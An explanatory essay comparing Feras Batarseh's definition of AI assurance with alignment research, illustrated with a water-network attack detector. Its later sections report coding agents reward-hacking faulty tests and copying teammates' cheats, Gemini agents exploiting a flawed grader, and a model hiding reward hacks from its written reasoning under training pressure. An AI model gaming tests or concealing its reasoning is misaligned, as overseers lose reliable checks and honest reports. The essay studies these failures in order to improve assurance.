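# Feras A. Batarseh's definition of AI assurance and how it compares with AI alignment research

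## What Batarseh means by AI assurance

AI assurance is the practice of checking that an artificial intelligence system's output has certain required qualities, both during development and for as long as the system is in use. Governments, companies and research institutes each define the term a little differently. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* by Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), a review of more than 200 papers on testing AI, offers one definition. The qualities it lists range from technical correctness to ethics and fairness.

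Feras A. Batarseh is an associate professor of biological systems engineering at Virginia Tech, where he directs the AI Assurance and Applications (A3) Lab. A biography on the site of RSU, a Latvian university, gives his rank as full professor. But Virginia Tech (2025) listed him as receiving tenure "at current rank of associate professor", and he is not among the new full professors announced by Virginia Tech (2026). He received his doctorate in computer engineering in 2011, and his early papers with A. J. Gonzalez were about validating expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists. He now works on the security of water systems, smart farming and agricultural policy, according to his Virginia Tech faculty page, *Feras Batarseh*. In 2022 he and the statistician Laura Freeman edited the book *AI Assurance*. The Commonwealth Cyber Initiative reported that its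 contributors include people from universities, industry and the US government.

Alignment research studies how to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when no one is checking. Researchers ask whether the specification (the written requirements, reward or training examples that define what a system should do) captures what people want, and whether the system is robust, meaning that it keeps behaving as intended when inputs change or an adversary interferes. They also ask whether a capable system could behave well during testing and pursue something else afterwards. Concern about catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI, motivates much of this work. Alignment researchers often start from the possibility that training has produced an unintended goal, while assurance engineers usually start from a product and its requirements.

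### Verification, validation and testing

Software engineers have long divided the checking of programs into verification and validation, and Batarseh and colleagues use existing definitions of both. Verification means checking whether the products of a development phase "satisfy the conditions imposed at the start of that phase". Validation means checking, during or at the end of development, whether the system "satisfies specified requirements". Testing includes both. They quote a software testing board's definition of testing, which covers planning and preparation as well as the tests themselves, and includes showing that a product is "fit for purpose" among the aims of testing.

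The survey's wording for validation does not contain the idea in that last phrase. A companion paper, *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance* (Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh, 2021), does include it, describing validation as "building the right system" and verification as "building the system right". A system can pass validation under one account and fail it under the other. Suppose a water company orders a model to detect cyberattacks, and the contract requires it to flag nine in ten attacks in a simulation. The model does so, but it also raises so many false alarms that the operators switch it off. It passes under the survey's wording because it satisfies the specified requirement, but fails under the companion paper's because it is the wrong system for the company.

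Both papers treat verification and validation as necessary but insufficient for AI, because a learning system can change after its engineers have checked it, whereas conventional software follows fixed instructions. This is the reason for adding the term "assurance". Batarseh and colleagues also write that people have rarely applied the word to conventional software. That claim is odd, since software quality assurance has been a trade for decades, but their definition doesn't depend on it.

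### The definition, phrase by phrase

Batarseh's lab has built DeepH2O, a model that monitors a water network for attacks. Such a model is a good test of the definition's wording. Many of these detectors learn the patterns of normal operation. *Deep-Learning Approach to the Detection and Localization of Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2018) describes a model that learns to reproduce the patterns of water flow and storage across a network. If the model reproduces new readings poorly, that may indicate an attack.

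One public test set, BATADAL, simulates seven tanks, eleven pumps and five valves under nine controllers. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes one of its attacks. The attacker alters a tank's level readings to look low, the controller keeps a valve open, and the tank overflows. The simulation of this attack is flawed because the tank returns to its regular cycle as soon as the attack ends, though a real one would need time to get rid of the excess water.

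In the 2021 definition, assurance is a process "applied at all stages of the AI engineering lifecycle". For the detector, engineers would check the sensor records before training, the model during training, and the alarms once the plant depends on them, so a certificate at delivery would not be enough. The engineers are best placed to show that the checks took place, though an outside auditor could inspect their records.

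The purpose of the process is "ensuring that any intelligent system is producing outcomes" with eight qualities. Batarseh and colleagues evaluate those outcomes at the level of the whole system, "where the decision or action is being taken". In the water example, the outcome is therefore the alarm and whatever a controller or an operator does about it, rather than the intermediate score inside the model.

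The list opens with "valid, verified, data-driven". Engineers can judge whether the detector is verified, for instance by confirming that the software keeps the readings in the right order and that each phase met its own conditions. They can also judge whether it is valid, if "valid" means that it meets written requirements. If "valid" means that it is the right system to build, the operators who will work with the alarms have to judge that.

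"Data-driven" is harder to define. Batarseh and colleagues include expert systems in their scope, and those systems follow rules written by specialists, so the term can hardly mean that every system must learn from data. A sensible reading is that outcomes should be based on data of adequate quality, since Batarseh and colleagues call the data and the algorithm the two pillars of their definition. For attack detectors, *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which presents a newer water dataset, gives two conditions: trustworthy labels and no leakage of information from the test data into the training data. Data engineers can check for leakage, but noticing that a simulated tank has lost its excess water instantly takes someone who knows the plant.

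Outcomes must also be "trustworthy and explainable to a layman". It is unclear whether "to a layman" applies to both qualities or only to "explainable". Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh explain trustworthiness as confidence that a decision is reliable and "could be the same outcome created by a human user". They compare this standard to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person. The detector would meet the standard if an experienced operator, looking at the same readings, might have raised the same alarm.

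Explainability in their account means that a lay person can understand both the algorithm and its rationale. For example, an engineer might show the water company's manager that the alarm went off because a tank's level appeared to fall while water was still flowing in. Only the manager can say whether that explanation was clear, so the survey calls explainability relative and subjective.

An outcome must also be "ethical in the context of its deployment". For the detector, this depends less on accuracy than on what happens after an alarm. If the system responds by closing valves, it may cut off a hospital. In the survey, Batarseh and his coauthors accept that people must judge such questions, in most cases experts from other fields, so the judges would include the utility's managers and public officials.

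Whether a system is "unbiased in its learning" is at least partly a statistical question. Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh distinguish statistical bias, which engineers can look for by measuring how closely a model fits its data, from bias that comes from skewed or incomplete data. For example, a detector trained only on summer readings may classify ordinary winter demand as an attack.

The final phrase, "fair to its users", is narrow, because the users of a detector are the plant's operators. If a poor district has fewer sensors and the model misses more attacks there, the residents suffer, even though they have never used the software. The companion paper's glossary has a wider test, under which an output should reflect "the whole population and its demographics". On that test the residents count, and they or a regulator would be better judges of fairness than the operators.

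### The longer version and the six assurance goals

Virginia Tech's research page for the A3 Lab gives a longer version of the definition, which adds that outcomes should be "resilient against adversaries, robust within its domain". The page credits the entire quotation to the 2021 survey, but those words appear in neither the journal article nor its preprint. They are also missing from the companion paper, which reprinted the definition in August 2021. The page cites no later work for the addition, so it is unclear whether the words came from the 2022 book, another paper or an edit to the website.

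The difference between the published definition and the longer version matters for an attack detector. An intruder can study the model and defeat it by keeping false readings just under its alarm threshold, without making it any less fair or explainable. Under the published definition, this is a failure of validity only if the requirements cover such tricks, or if validity means building the right system. Under the longer version, it counts as a failure regardless.

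A third list dates from 2022, when Batarseh and Freeman gave a conference tutorial with colleagues from Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Enabling AI Adoption through Assurance* (Chandrasekaran, Batarseh and colleagues, 2022) sets out six assurance goals in pairs: explainable and trustworthy AI, safe and secure AI, and fair and ethical AI.

| Qualities | 2021 definition | Lab website | 2022 goals |
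|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable, trustworthy, ethical, fair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Valid, verified, data-driven, unbiased | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resilient against adversaries, robust | No | Yes | No |
| Safe, secure | No | No | Yes |

The tutorial does cover verification and validation, as a separate topic before the goals. It includes "safe" among those goals, whereas the 2021 definition does not. The survey still discusses safety. It says that safety matters more in defence systems than in education or energy, and it lists when to "claim victory on AI safety" as an open question. It also reports finding few papers on safe AI, citing as an example a 2018 review by Tom Everitt and colleagues of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, which is close to alignment research. By 2022, "safe" was also in the subtitle of Batarseh and Freeman's book, although an earlier announcement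 on Batarseh's faculty page gave a subtitle without it.

### Objections to the wording

"Ensuring" is too strong a word for anything that rests on testing. The BATADAL test data contain seven attacks. A detector that catches only 65% of attacks would catch all seven about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05), assuming the attacks are independent and typical of what an intruder would try. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British government's defence laboratory (Dstl), says more modestly that assurance provides confidence that adverse events are unlikely but does not guarantee complete safety.

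The best reply comes from an article by Freeman, Batarseh and colleagues (2022), written with the NIST researchers. They say that providing guarantees "involves quantifying capabilities and the associated risks". On that reading, an assured detector comes with a measured catch rate and a stated uncertainty. This is a fair account of what engineers can deliver, but it does not fit everything the group has written. Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh ask for assurances that an algorithm will perform "as intended and without failure", which no catch rate can provide.

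Including "trustworthy" in the list of things to check is also somewhat circular, because people carry out assurance to find out whether they can trust a system. A report from IDA, a US defence research institute, suggests a way to avoid this by separating a system's trustworthiness from people's ability to "understand and characterize" it. A detector may deserve trust before anyone has shown that it does, and assurance then means showing that it does.

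This removes the circularity, provided that trustworthiness has a meaning of its own, such as reliability. The Turing-test comparison does not help, because an attack detector should not be judged by how closely it matches human judgement. An intruder who falsifies a tank's level reading is trying to fool the human operators as well as the controller, and the model is useful precisely when it raises an alarm that the operators would not.

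The eight qualities can also conflict, and the definition does not rank them. A detailed public explanation of each alarm would help residents understand the detector, but it would also help an intruder evade it. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, cites the 2021 survey in *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025) and notes that the goals of assurance can involve trade-offs like this one.

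Batarseh and his co-authors reply that the right order of goals depends on the setting. *AI Assurance using Causal Inference* (Svetovidov, Rahman and Batarseh, 2021) puts safety ahead of ethics in military applications and fairness first in automated hiring. That seems right, although many people would dispute the military example, and it leaves open who decides. The chapter also suggests that developers can build a metric for each goal into the objective function, the quantity that training optimises. In the simplest case, training would minimise E + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …, where E is the model's error, each A measures how far the model falls short of one goal, and each w is a weight. This would make the decision explicit, because whoever sets the weights decides how much of one goal to give up for another.

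Alignment researchers would probably question the word "outcomes" most, because a system can produce good outcomes for bad reasons. For example, a detector might learn to recognise simulated attacks by the tank's sudden return to its regular cycle. It would score well on the test data but miss the same attack at a real plant, where the water takes time to drain.

The definition offers some help here because it covers every stage of development and requires explanations. Svetovidov and colleagues describe methods that look inside the algorithm, such as following how a neural network's weights change during training. They also suggest checking a less explainable model against a causal graph, which maps which variables influence which. Either method might expose the detector's shortcut, which attention to the development process alone might miss. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*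 (2026) argues that process and outcomes each give an incomplete signal, so its framework covers both, but it uses "process" to mean how people designed and deployed the system, which assessors learn about through interviews. A careful team can follow good practice and still train a model that relies on a quirk of its data. An explanation written for a layman is also a weak safeguard, because it can be clear and plausible without describing what drove the output.

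Batarseh and colleagues call their definition "by design generic" because they wanted it to apply to expert systems, neural networks and robots alike. The drawback is that it contains no thresholds, so each project must decide how many false alarms a week a valid detector may raise, or how much worse it may perform in one district than in another. Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh explain why in their companion paper, noting that a variance of 0.1 in a company's revenue forecast is far more benign than the same variance in a robot performing open-heart surgery.

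## How the definition is put into practice

Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh turned the definition into a six-step working procedure in *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance*: define; measure; characterize and add context; plan strategy; execute and analyze; monitor and improve. The names resemble the steps of Six Sigma, a quality-control method from manufacturing (define, measure, analyze, improve, control), and the paper's bibliography includes a guide to that method. The steps are general enough for any AI system. The example below applies them to the water-attack detector, using illustrative figures.

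### The six steps, applied to a water network

To define the task, the engineers answer questions about the domain, the organisation's mission, the type of AI, its fit with existing science and the goals it must meet. One of the questions in *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance* is how the AI contributes where earlier methods failed. A water company probably has simple alarms for an overfull tank, so a neural network is worth adding only if it catches something those alarms miss. The engineers also decide how to build in prior knowledge, such as the fact that the change in a tank's volume equals inflow minus outflow. Suppose the company then puts safety and security first, and asks for a detector that catches nine in ten attacks with at most two false alarms a week.

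The second step, measure, covers algorithm performance, security, trustworthiness, explainability and ethicality. Performance is the easiest to measure, but the choice of metric matters. If attacks take up 1% of all hours, a model that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. The company would do better to track precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks that the model catches). Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh note that engineers may weight false positives and false negatives differently. For security, the engineers might test for data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Mao, Yardimci and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI Solutions for Cyberbiosecurity Challenges in Water Supply Systems*, describe this as a persistent problem in critical uses of AI. The companion paper's glossary defines ethicality as an algorithm's ability to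 incorporate moral judgements. This has no obvious unit, so a water company would need a substitute, such as the number of households that lose their supply after a false alarm.

Characterizing the detector means finding out where its results hold. A detector with an average catch rate of 90% could catch 98% of attacks that make a tank overflow but only 60% of attacks on pumps. The context also affects how reliable the numbers are. Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh distinguish between full, partial and absent "ground truth", meaning knowledge of the correct answers. Engineers know exactly which hours of a simulation contain an attack, but at a working plant they know only about the attacks someone has discovered, so a recall figure from the plant may be too high.

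Planning mostly means deciding which tests to run and how many. To show with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least nine in ten attacks, the engineers would need it to catch 29 independent attacks without a miss, since a detector that catches 90% of attacks would do that with a probability of only 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. The seven attacks in the BATADAL test data are far too few. The team could simulate more, or stage them on a physical rig, where tanks drain realistically. Virginia Tech's A3 Lab has published a paper on a testbed of this kind, called ACWA.

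When the engineers run the tests and analyse the results, they have to choose an alarm threshold. Sikder and Batarseh (2021) explain in *Outlier Detection using AI* that a detection algorithm may give each reading a score for how unusual it is, which a threshold then turns into a yes or no. The score contains more information, but decision-makers usually want the yes or no. With one reading an hour, or 168 a week, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 1.7 false alarms a week, which is within the company's limit, while a rate of 2% produces about 3.4, which exceeds it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Sikder and Batarseh want domain experts to set the boundary between noise and true outliers, so the plant's operators should help choose the threshold.

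The last step, monitor and improve, departs most from older practice. Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh write that test programmes have traditionally ended when a system enters service, and argue that AI makes continued testing more necessary. MITRE also defines assurance as continuing throughout a system's life cycle, but describes it as discovering, assessing and managing risk.

### Leaving the operating envelope

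Engineers have to keep monitoring because a model's test results hold only under certain conditions. Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh call these conditions the operating envelope, and define it by the "external factors that impact data acquisition" and so affect the model's training, testing and operation. For the detector, these factors include the season, customers' demand, the pipe layout and the state of the sensors. Sreng (2024) notes that nitrate sensors, for example, are vulnerable to environmental conditions in *Trustworthy Soft Sensing in Water Supply Systems using Deep Learning*, a master's thesis that Batarseh supervised. The thesis concerns a "soft sensor", a model that estimates a quantity from other data. A soft sensor could be used to check a physical one, but its results also hold only within an operating envelope.

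In January, the false-alarm rate of the detector trained only on summer readings might rise from 1% to 10%, or about 17 false alarms a week. The operators may start to ignore the alarms or raise the threshold until the alarms stop, and either response would make an intruder harder to detect. Retraining on recent readings is a better remedy, but if an intruder is already falsifying those readings, the new model will learn the falsified pattern as normal.

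A detector of unusual readings is especially hard to monitor in this way, because readings from outside the envelope are also unusual. Operators can't tell from an alarm alone whether someone is attacking the network or the weather has changed. They need other evidence, such as temperature records, maintenance logs or a second set of sensors. Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh recommend minimising the factors that change the envelope. A company can calibrate its sensors on schedule, but it can't control the weather, so it also needs a rule for what happens once conditions have changed. For example, operators might go back to the simple tank-level alarms until engineers have retested the model.

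### Specific methods for a generic definition

Although their definition applies to every kind of AI, Batarseh and colleagues advise engineers to design each assurance method for a specific domain, AI subarea and goal. For the detector, these would be water supply, deep learning and security. The companion paper lists seven subareas and the 2022 tutorial lists six goals, so covering every combination separately would require 42 methods in each domain.

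This much specialisation is justified because systems differ in how they can be checked and in how much harm their errors do. With supervised learning, engineers can compare predictions with known answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, has no predefined outcome to compare with, so the survey puts more weight on checking the data and testing hypotheses. The consequences of an error also vary, even within one domain. A news release carried by EEJournal describes another of the lab's water projects, a deep-learning model that helps a treatment plant predict spikes in flow, so that it can treat more water with less reliance on harsher chemical treatment. Engineers should set the alarm for these spikes differently from the alarm for attacks, because missing a spike may only require extra chemicals, while missing an attack may flood a street.

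The scheme works less well for a general-purpose model that a company might use to write code, answer customers and summarise safety reports. Such a model belongs to no single domain, and testing it separately for each use could miss a fault that affects all of them.

Specificity is one of the survey's five closing recommendations. Another is to check data quality, because faults in the data eventually appear in the algorithm. The survey also advises engineers to look for "invisible issues" routinely instead of waiting for something to go wrong. That advice suits a detector that may have learned a quirk of its simulated data. A further recommendation is to involve users step by step, particularly where the engineers lack expertise in the field.

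Batarseh and colleagues' advice to automate assurance is more doubtful. They argue that automation can reduce human error, partly because it is difficult to judge whether an assurance method is valid. But an automated test contains any mistakes its writers made, and a flawed simulator will give the same wrong answer each time it runs. Batarseh and colleagues also accept that people must judge whether outcomes are ethical. It would be sensible to automate repeatable checks, such as looking for test data in the training set, and let people decide which consequences are acceptable.

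### How the survey scored the literature

These recommendations are based on a review of work from 1985 to 2021. Batarseh and colleagues searched for "assurance", "validation", "verification" and "testing" across nine subareas of AI, then widened the search to topics such as data bias and explainable AI. They found more than 200 papers with relevant methods. They scored each paper zero or one on each of ten metrics and added up the scores.

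| Metric | A paper earns the point if |
|---|---|
| Relevance | It focuses on the inner workings of AI systems |
| Method | It describes a formal method |
| Results | Its authors declare success and give success rates |
| Dataset | It has a big dataset for testing |
| Size | Its method could work on big real-world systems |
| Success | Its authors declare that they achieved an assured AI system |
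| Limitations | The method has no obvious limitations |
| Generality | The method could work for many AI systems |
| Application | Its authors applied the method in the real world |
| Comparison | Its authors compared the method with others |

A 2020 paper on explainable AI by D'Alterio and colleagues scores all ten points. It presents a classifier that uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2015 paper on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, scores only five, although the survey treats the problem as critical to the assurance of neural networks.

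Two works close to alignment research score three each: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a 2016 research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, and the 2018 review of artificial general intelligence safety by Everitt and colleagues. Both earn points only for relevance, generality and comparison. Reviews and agendas score low whatever their subject because they seldom have a dataset or a success rate, so these scores don't imply a dismissal of alignment. Adadi and Berrada's 2018 review of explainable AI, the topic Batarseh and colleagues call central to the field, earns the same three points, and Batarseh's own 2015 review with Gonzalez scores four.

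The scale may favour recent work for a similar reason, since researchers who tested expert systems in the 1980s could hardly have supplied a big dataset. Of the 16 papers that score nine or ten, 14 date from 2019 or later and none is from before 2016.

The survey's authors chose the metrics and did the scoring themselves, and they report no measure of how closely independent scorers would agree. They scored some of their own papers, including one by Batarseh and Kulkarni that received eight points. They gave Batarseh's 2015 review four points, which suggests that they did not simply favour their own work, and they published the detailed scores so that others could check them.

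A more serious problem is that two of the ten metrics give a paper points for success that its own authors claim. A careful experiment showing that a popular assurance method fails could lose both points, even though engineers would badly need that result. The limitations metric may add to the problem if scorers find a limitation more obvious when the authors admit it.

The scores also only weakly support the advice about specificity. Batarseh and colleagues conclude that the most successful methods, those scoring eight or more, were specific to one subarea and goal and included extensive experiments. But the scale gives points for datasets, results and applications, so papers with experiments were bound to score well. It also gives a point for generality, which puts narrow methods at a disadvantage. One of the two papers with a perfect score, by Tao and colleagues, is listed under "Generic"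 in the survey's table. The table omits domain because many papers did not state it, so the scores cannot show whether methods for a single domain work better.

Batarseh and colleagues also say that research is undeniably growing, "especially in the area of assurance", and plot trend lines for eleven categories. The lines' p-values range from 0.15 for reinforcement learning to 0.97 for expert systems. A p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least that strong if there were no real trend, and researchers commonly look for a value below 0.05. All eleven values are well above that, including the 0.44 for explainable AI. The lines are therefore not evidence of growth, though the field may well have grown, since a single line through noisy yearly counts can miss a late surge.

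### From scoring papers to scoring AI systems

In *Model-Agnostic Scoring Methods for Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (2022), Sikder, Batarseh, Pei Wang and Nitish Gorentala present two pipelines that score AI systems themselves, rather than papers about them, on goals including explainability, safety and security. "Model-agnostic" means that the scoring does not depend on which algorithm a system uses. They tested the pipelines on a water distribution network and a telecommunications network.

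In their 2021 survey, Batarseh and his co-authors recommended methods specific to one subarea and goal. A year later, he and a different group of co-authors nearly reversed that advice, criticizing existing methods for serving only one domain and one algorithm. The two positions are compatible if engineers use specific tests to produce the evidence and a common scale to report it. A common scale would let a company compare a neural network with a set of hand-written rules. However, water and telecommunications are both infrastructure networks, so success on both would be weak evidence that the approach works for a system that screens job applicants.

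Sikder and colleagues also write that people generally think several assurance goals can't be met without major trade-offs. Separate scores at least show these trade-offs, which an average would hide. For example, if one detector scores 0.9 for explainability and 0.5 for security, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8, both average 0.7, but a company that expects a skilled intruder should probably choose the second.

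A developer that scores its own system has an interest in high scores. *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance* allows for an outside assessor, but most of its steps are easiest for the developer's own engineers to carry out. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a process for outsiders and tried it on two AI systems. They write that few existing resources for evaluating AI both cover the whole process and give guidance that people can act on.

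The Virginia Tech lab's list of selected publications runs to 2024 and consists mostly of work on water, farming and trade. It includes two papers on language: one from 2022 on a system for checking claims, and a 2023 survey of methods for explaining the outputs of language-processing models. None of the titles mentions large language models or AI agents. Sikder, the first author of the scoring paper, has since moved to Old Dominion University and lists both topics among his research interests.

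## Robustness, specification and catastrophic risk in assurance and in alignment research

Alignment researchers also use the word "assurance", but more narrowly than Batarseh does. DeepMind's safety team started a research blog in September 2018 with a post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues that sorted AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). The page for *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance as "monitoring, understanding and controlling system activity before and during its operation".

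In DeepMind's scheme, assurance is one part of safety, whereas Batarseh and his co-authors make safety one goal of assurance. The difference could cause trouble in a contract. A water company that bought assurance in DeepMind's sense would get tools for monitoring and overriding its attack detector. If it bought assurance in Batarseh's sense, it would also get evidence that the detector is valid, fair to its users and explainable to a layman.

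CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, groups AI safety problems under the same three headings. It leaves out integrating AI into existing networks and training operators to work with it, though it considers both worthy of attention. At a water plant, poor integration or training could make the detector useless.

### Robustness and the operating envelope

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an earlier DeepMind paper, separates robustness from specification more exactly. It presents a set of small simulated environments for agents that learn from reward. The agent receives a reward, R, but the researchers judge it by a performance function, P, which the agent never sees. When R and P agree, a failure is a robustness problem, because the agent had the right objective but didn't achieve it. When they differ, it is a specification problem, because an agent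 can earn a high R and still do badly on P.

Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh's glossary in *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance* defines robustness as a model's ability to scale to "other similar but different data sets" and give consistent results. An engineer could test this by training a detector on one town's network and running it on readings from the next town. The glossary doesn't specify how similar the data must be, so the engineer has to decide. Batarseh and colleagues also include deep learning's sensitivity to adversarial attacks among the known problems that assurance should tackle, so they consider a wider range of failures than the glossary entry covers.

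Alignment researchers also worry about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. For example, engineers might train an AI controller to keep a hospital's tank full. If that tank is also the highest in the network, the controller could learn to fill the highest tank instead. When the company later builds a higher one elsewhere, the controller fills it efficiently while the hospital runs short. A test of consistency could miss this fault, because the controller has consistently filled the highest tank.

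The operating envelope would catch some of these failures, such as the summer-trained detector's trouble in winter. If the engineers had listed the network's layout as a condition, the new tank would trigger a retest. But the retest would reveal the wrong goal only if someone measured the level in the hospital's tank. If the engineers measured only how steadily the controller kept its chosen tank full, the controller would pass again.

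An intruder who keeps false readings within their normal range would go unnoticed because the outside conditions would appear unchanged. The envelope is also little help with a system that behaves well only when observed, a problem Leike and colleagues included among their test problems as the "absent supervisor". Engineers could list supervision as one of the conditions, but then every test would take place inside the envelope and much of the system's operation outside it. Developers of large models now look for signs that a model behaves differently under observation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

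### When the requirements are wrong

Checking a system against its requirements only helps if the requirements are right. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, made the problem of wrong requirements a standard topic in alignment research. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. The robot could earn this reward by cleaning the room or by disabling its own vision. Researchers call the second strategy reward hacking. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* terms, the reward R depends on what the robot sees, while the performance measure P depends on the state of the room, so disabling its vision raises R without raising P.

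Ten years later, reward hacking is a practical problem with coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave such agents programming problems in which one expected answer in the test file was wrong, so every correct program failed one test. The instructions forbade the agents to modify the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified. Of the agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna alone, 7% cheated, typically by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test's input.

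Vaid tested lone agents that began with an empty record of earlier work. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when they were not told this. The statement was true and left the rule against cheating in place, but it revealed which of the agents' instructions the grader would enforce.

An engineer who verified these programs against the visible tests would have approved every program that cheated and rejected every correct one. Validation against written requirements would do better if the engineer counted the rule against cheating as a requirement. But neither check would show that the test's expected answer was wrong, because finding that error requires someone to compare the test with the program's purpose.

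Assurance engineers can reasonably reply that validation with users, which checks whether the right system was built, exists to find wrong requirements. Suppose the water company rewards a controller for keeping pressure steady at its sensors, and the controller does so by cutting the supply to a street without sensors. The residents will complain, and the company will learn that its requirement was wrong. Vaid's results also offer some support for this reply. An AI reviewer that read the submitted code, instead of relying on the test score, approved only 1 of 172 cheats.

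The reply is weaker when users cannot judge the output. Residents know when a tap runs dry, but few customers can read thousands of lines of code, so they rely on tests. The reply also depends on complaints arriving in time. A water company can restore the pressure in a street within hours, but some mistakes are too harmful to be discovered in use.

### Explanations that leave things out

The reasoning a language model writes out before it answers is the explanation a layman can most easily follow. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what can happen when training puts pressure on that reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

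During the run, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, but hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, so someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

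In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The result comes from only one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the finding has precedents. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which agents trained against a monitor of their reasoning kept hacking and wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the training run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

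This result is a problem for explanations that rely on a model's account of itself, but the survey also covers methods that do not. Batarseh and colleagues discuss layer-wise relevance propagation, which estimates how much each layer and neuron of a network affected an outcome. They also say that attribution, or finding which variables influence an outcome most, is essential to all forms of AI assurance. But a layman cannot understand a list of neuron scores, so someone has to explain it in plain language, and that person can also leave things out.

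A more reliable check is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Vaid's agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the team's records showed it was acceptable. Since written reasoning can omit the real causes, Vaid puts more weight on experiments that changed only the label on the cheat. Engineers could test an attack detector the same way. If the explanation for an alarm is a falling tank level, they can replay the same hour with the level held steady and see whether the alarm still sounds. The survey also lists causation among its essential concepts, so this would be a natural extension of its approach.

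### Several agents at once

For multi-agent systems, Batarseh and colleagues call for "validating every agent, and verifying the integration of agents". The survey devotes only one sentence to this advice, but they were familiar with the subject. The companion paper cites a 2021 framework for testing multi-agent systems by Erin Lanus, Freeman and others.

Vaid's experiments are a hard case for this advice. Agents in teams could open a shared file of their teammates' code submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. An agent's behaviour depended heavily on the file's contents.

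| What a gpt-5.6-luna agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer in nearly every case | 34% |

Validating every agent separately would have missed most of this. An agent that follows the rules 93% of the time might pass, depending on the requirement, but the measured rate would be a poor guide to its behaviour in a team. If 16 agents each cheat independently with a probability of 7%, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%, and one accepted cheat is enough to influence the rest. The model's cheating rate also varies between experiments. In another experiment, where large teams worked on one problem with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated.

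Verifying the integration would have found the fault if the engineers had run the whole team and checked every submission against the rule on cheating. Confirming only that agents can read the shared file and that each label matches the test result would have missed it, because all of that worked as designed. The survey holds that engineers should evaluate outcomes at the level of the whole system, so the integration check is the one to rely on, provided that it covers behaviour as well as connections. Vaid likewise recommends that evaluators let agents see one another's graded work.

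The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so validating each agent under those conditions would help a company choose between models. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often one would arise in ordinary use.

A case at Google DeepMind shows that agents can exploit a flawed grader unprompted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 formal mathematics conjectures. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), they had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and raised the alarm. Vaid notes that these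 agents lacked the tools to stop the spread.

The timing of warnings also matters. In Vaid's experiments, after a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Adding a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid therefore suggests running hidden tests before the system labels any work as accepted. Assurance engineers are well placed to build this sort of measure because it changes the process around the model rather than the model itself.

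### Catastrophic risk

Neither the definition nor the rest of the survey mentions catastrophic risk, though the definition's generic wording could cover it. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* uses an engineering sense of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and a small chance of mass casualties may well be unacceptable. One of the survey's closing questions, "When to allow human intervention (and when not to)?", also touches on loss of control. Leike and colleagues study a related problem called safe interruptibility, which is whether people can interrupt an agent without it learning to avoid or seek the interruption.

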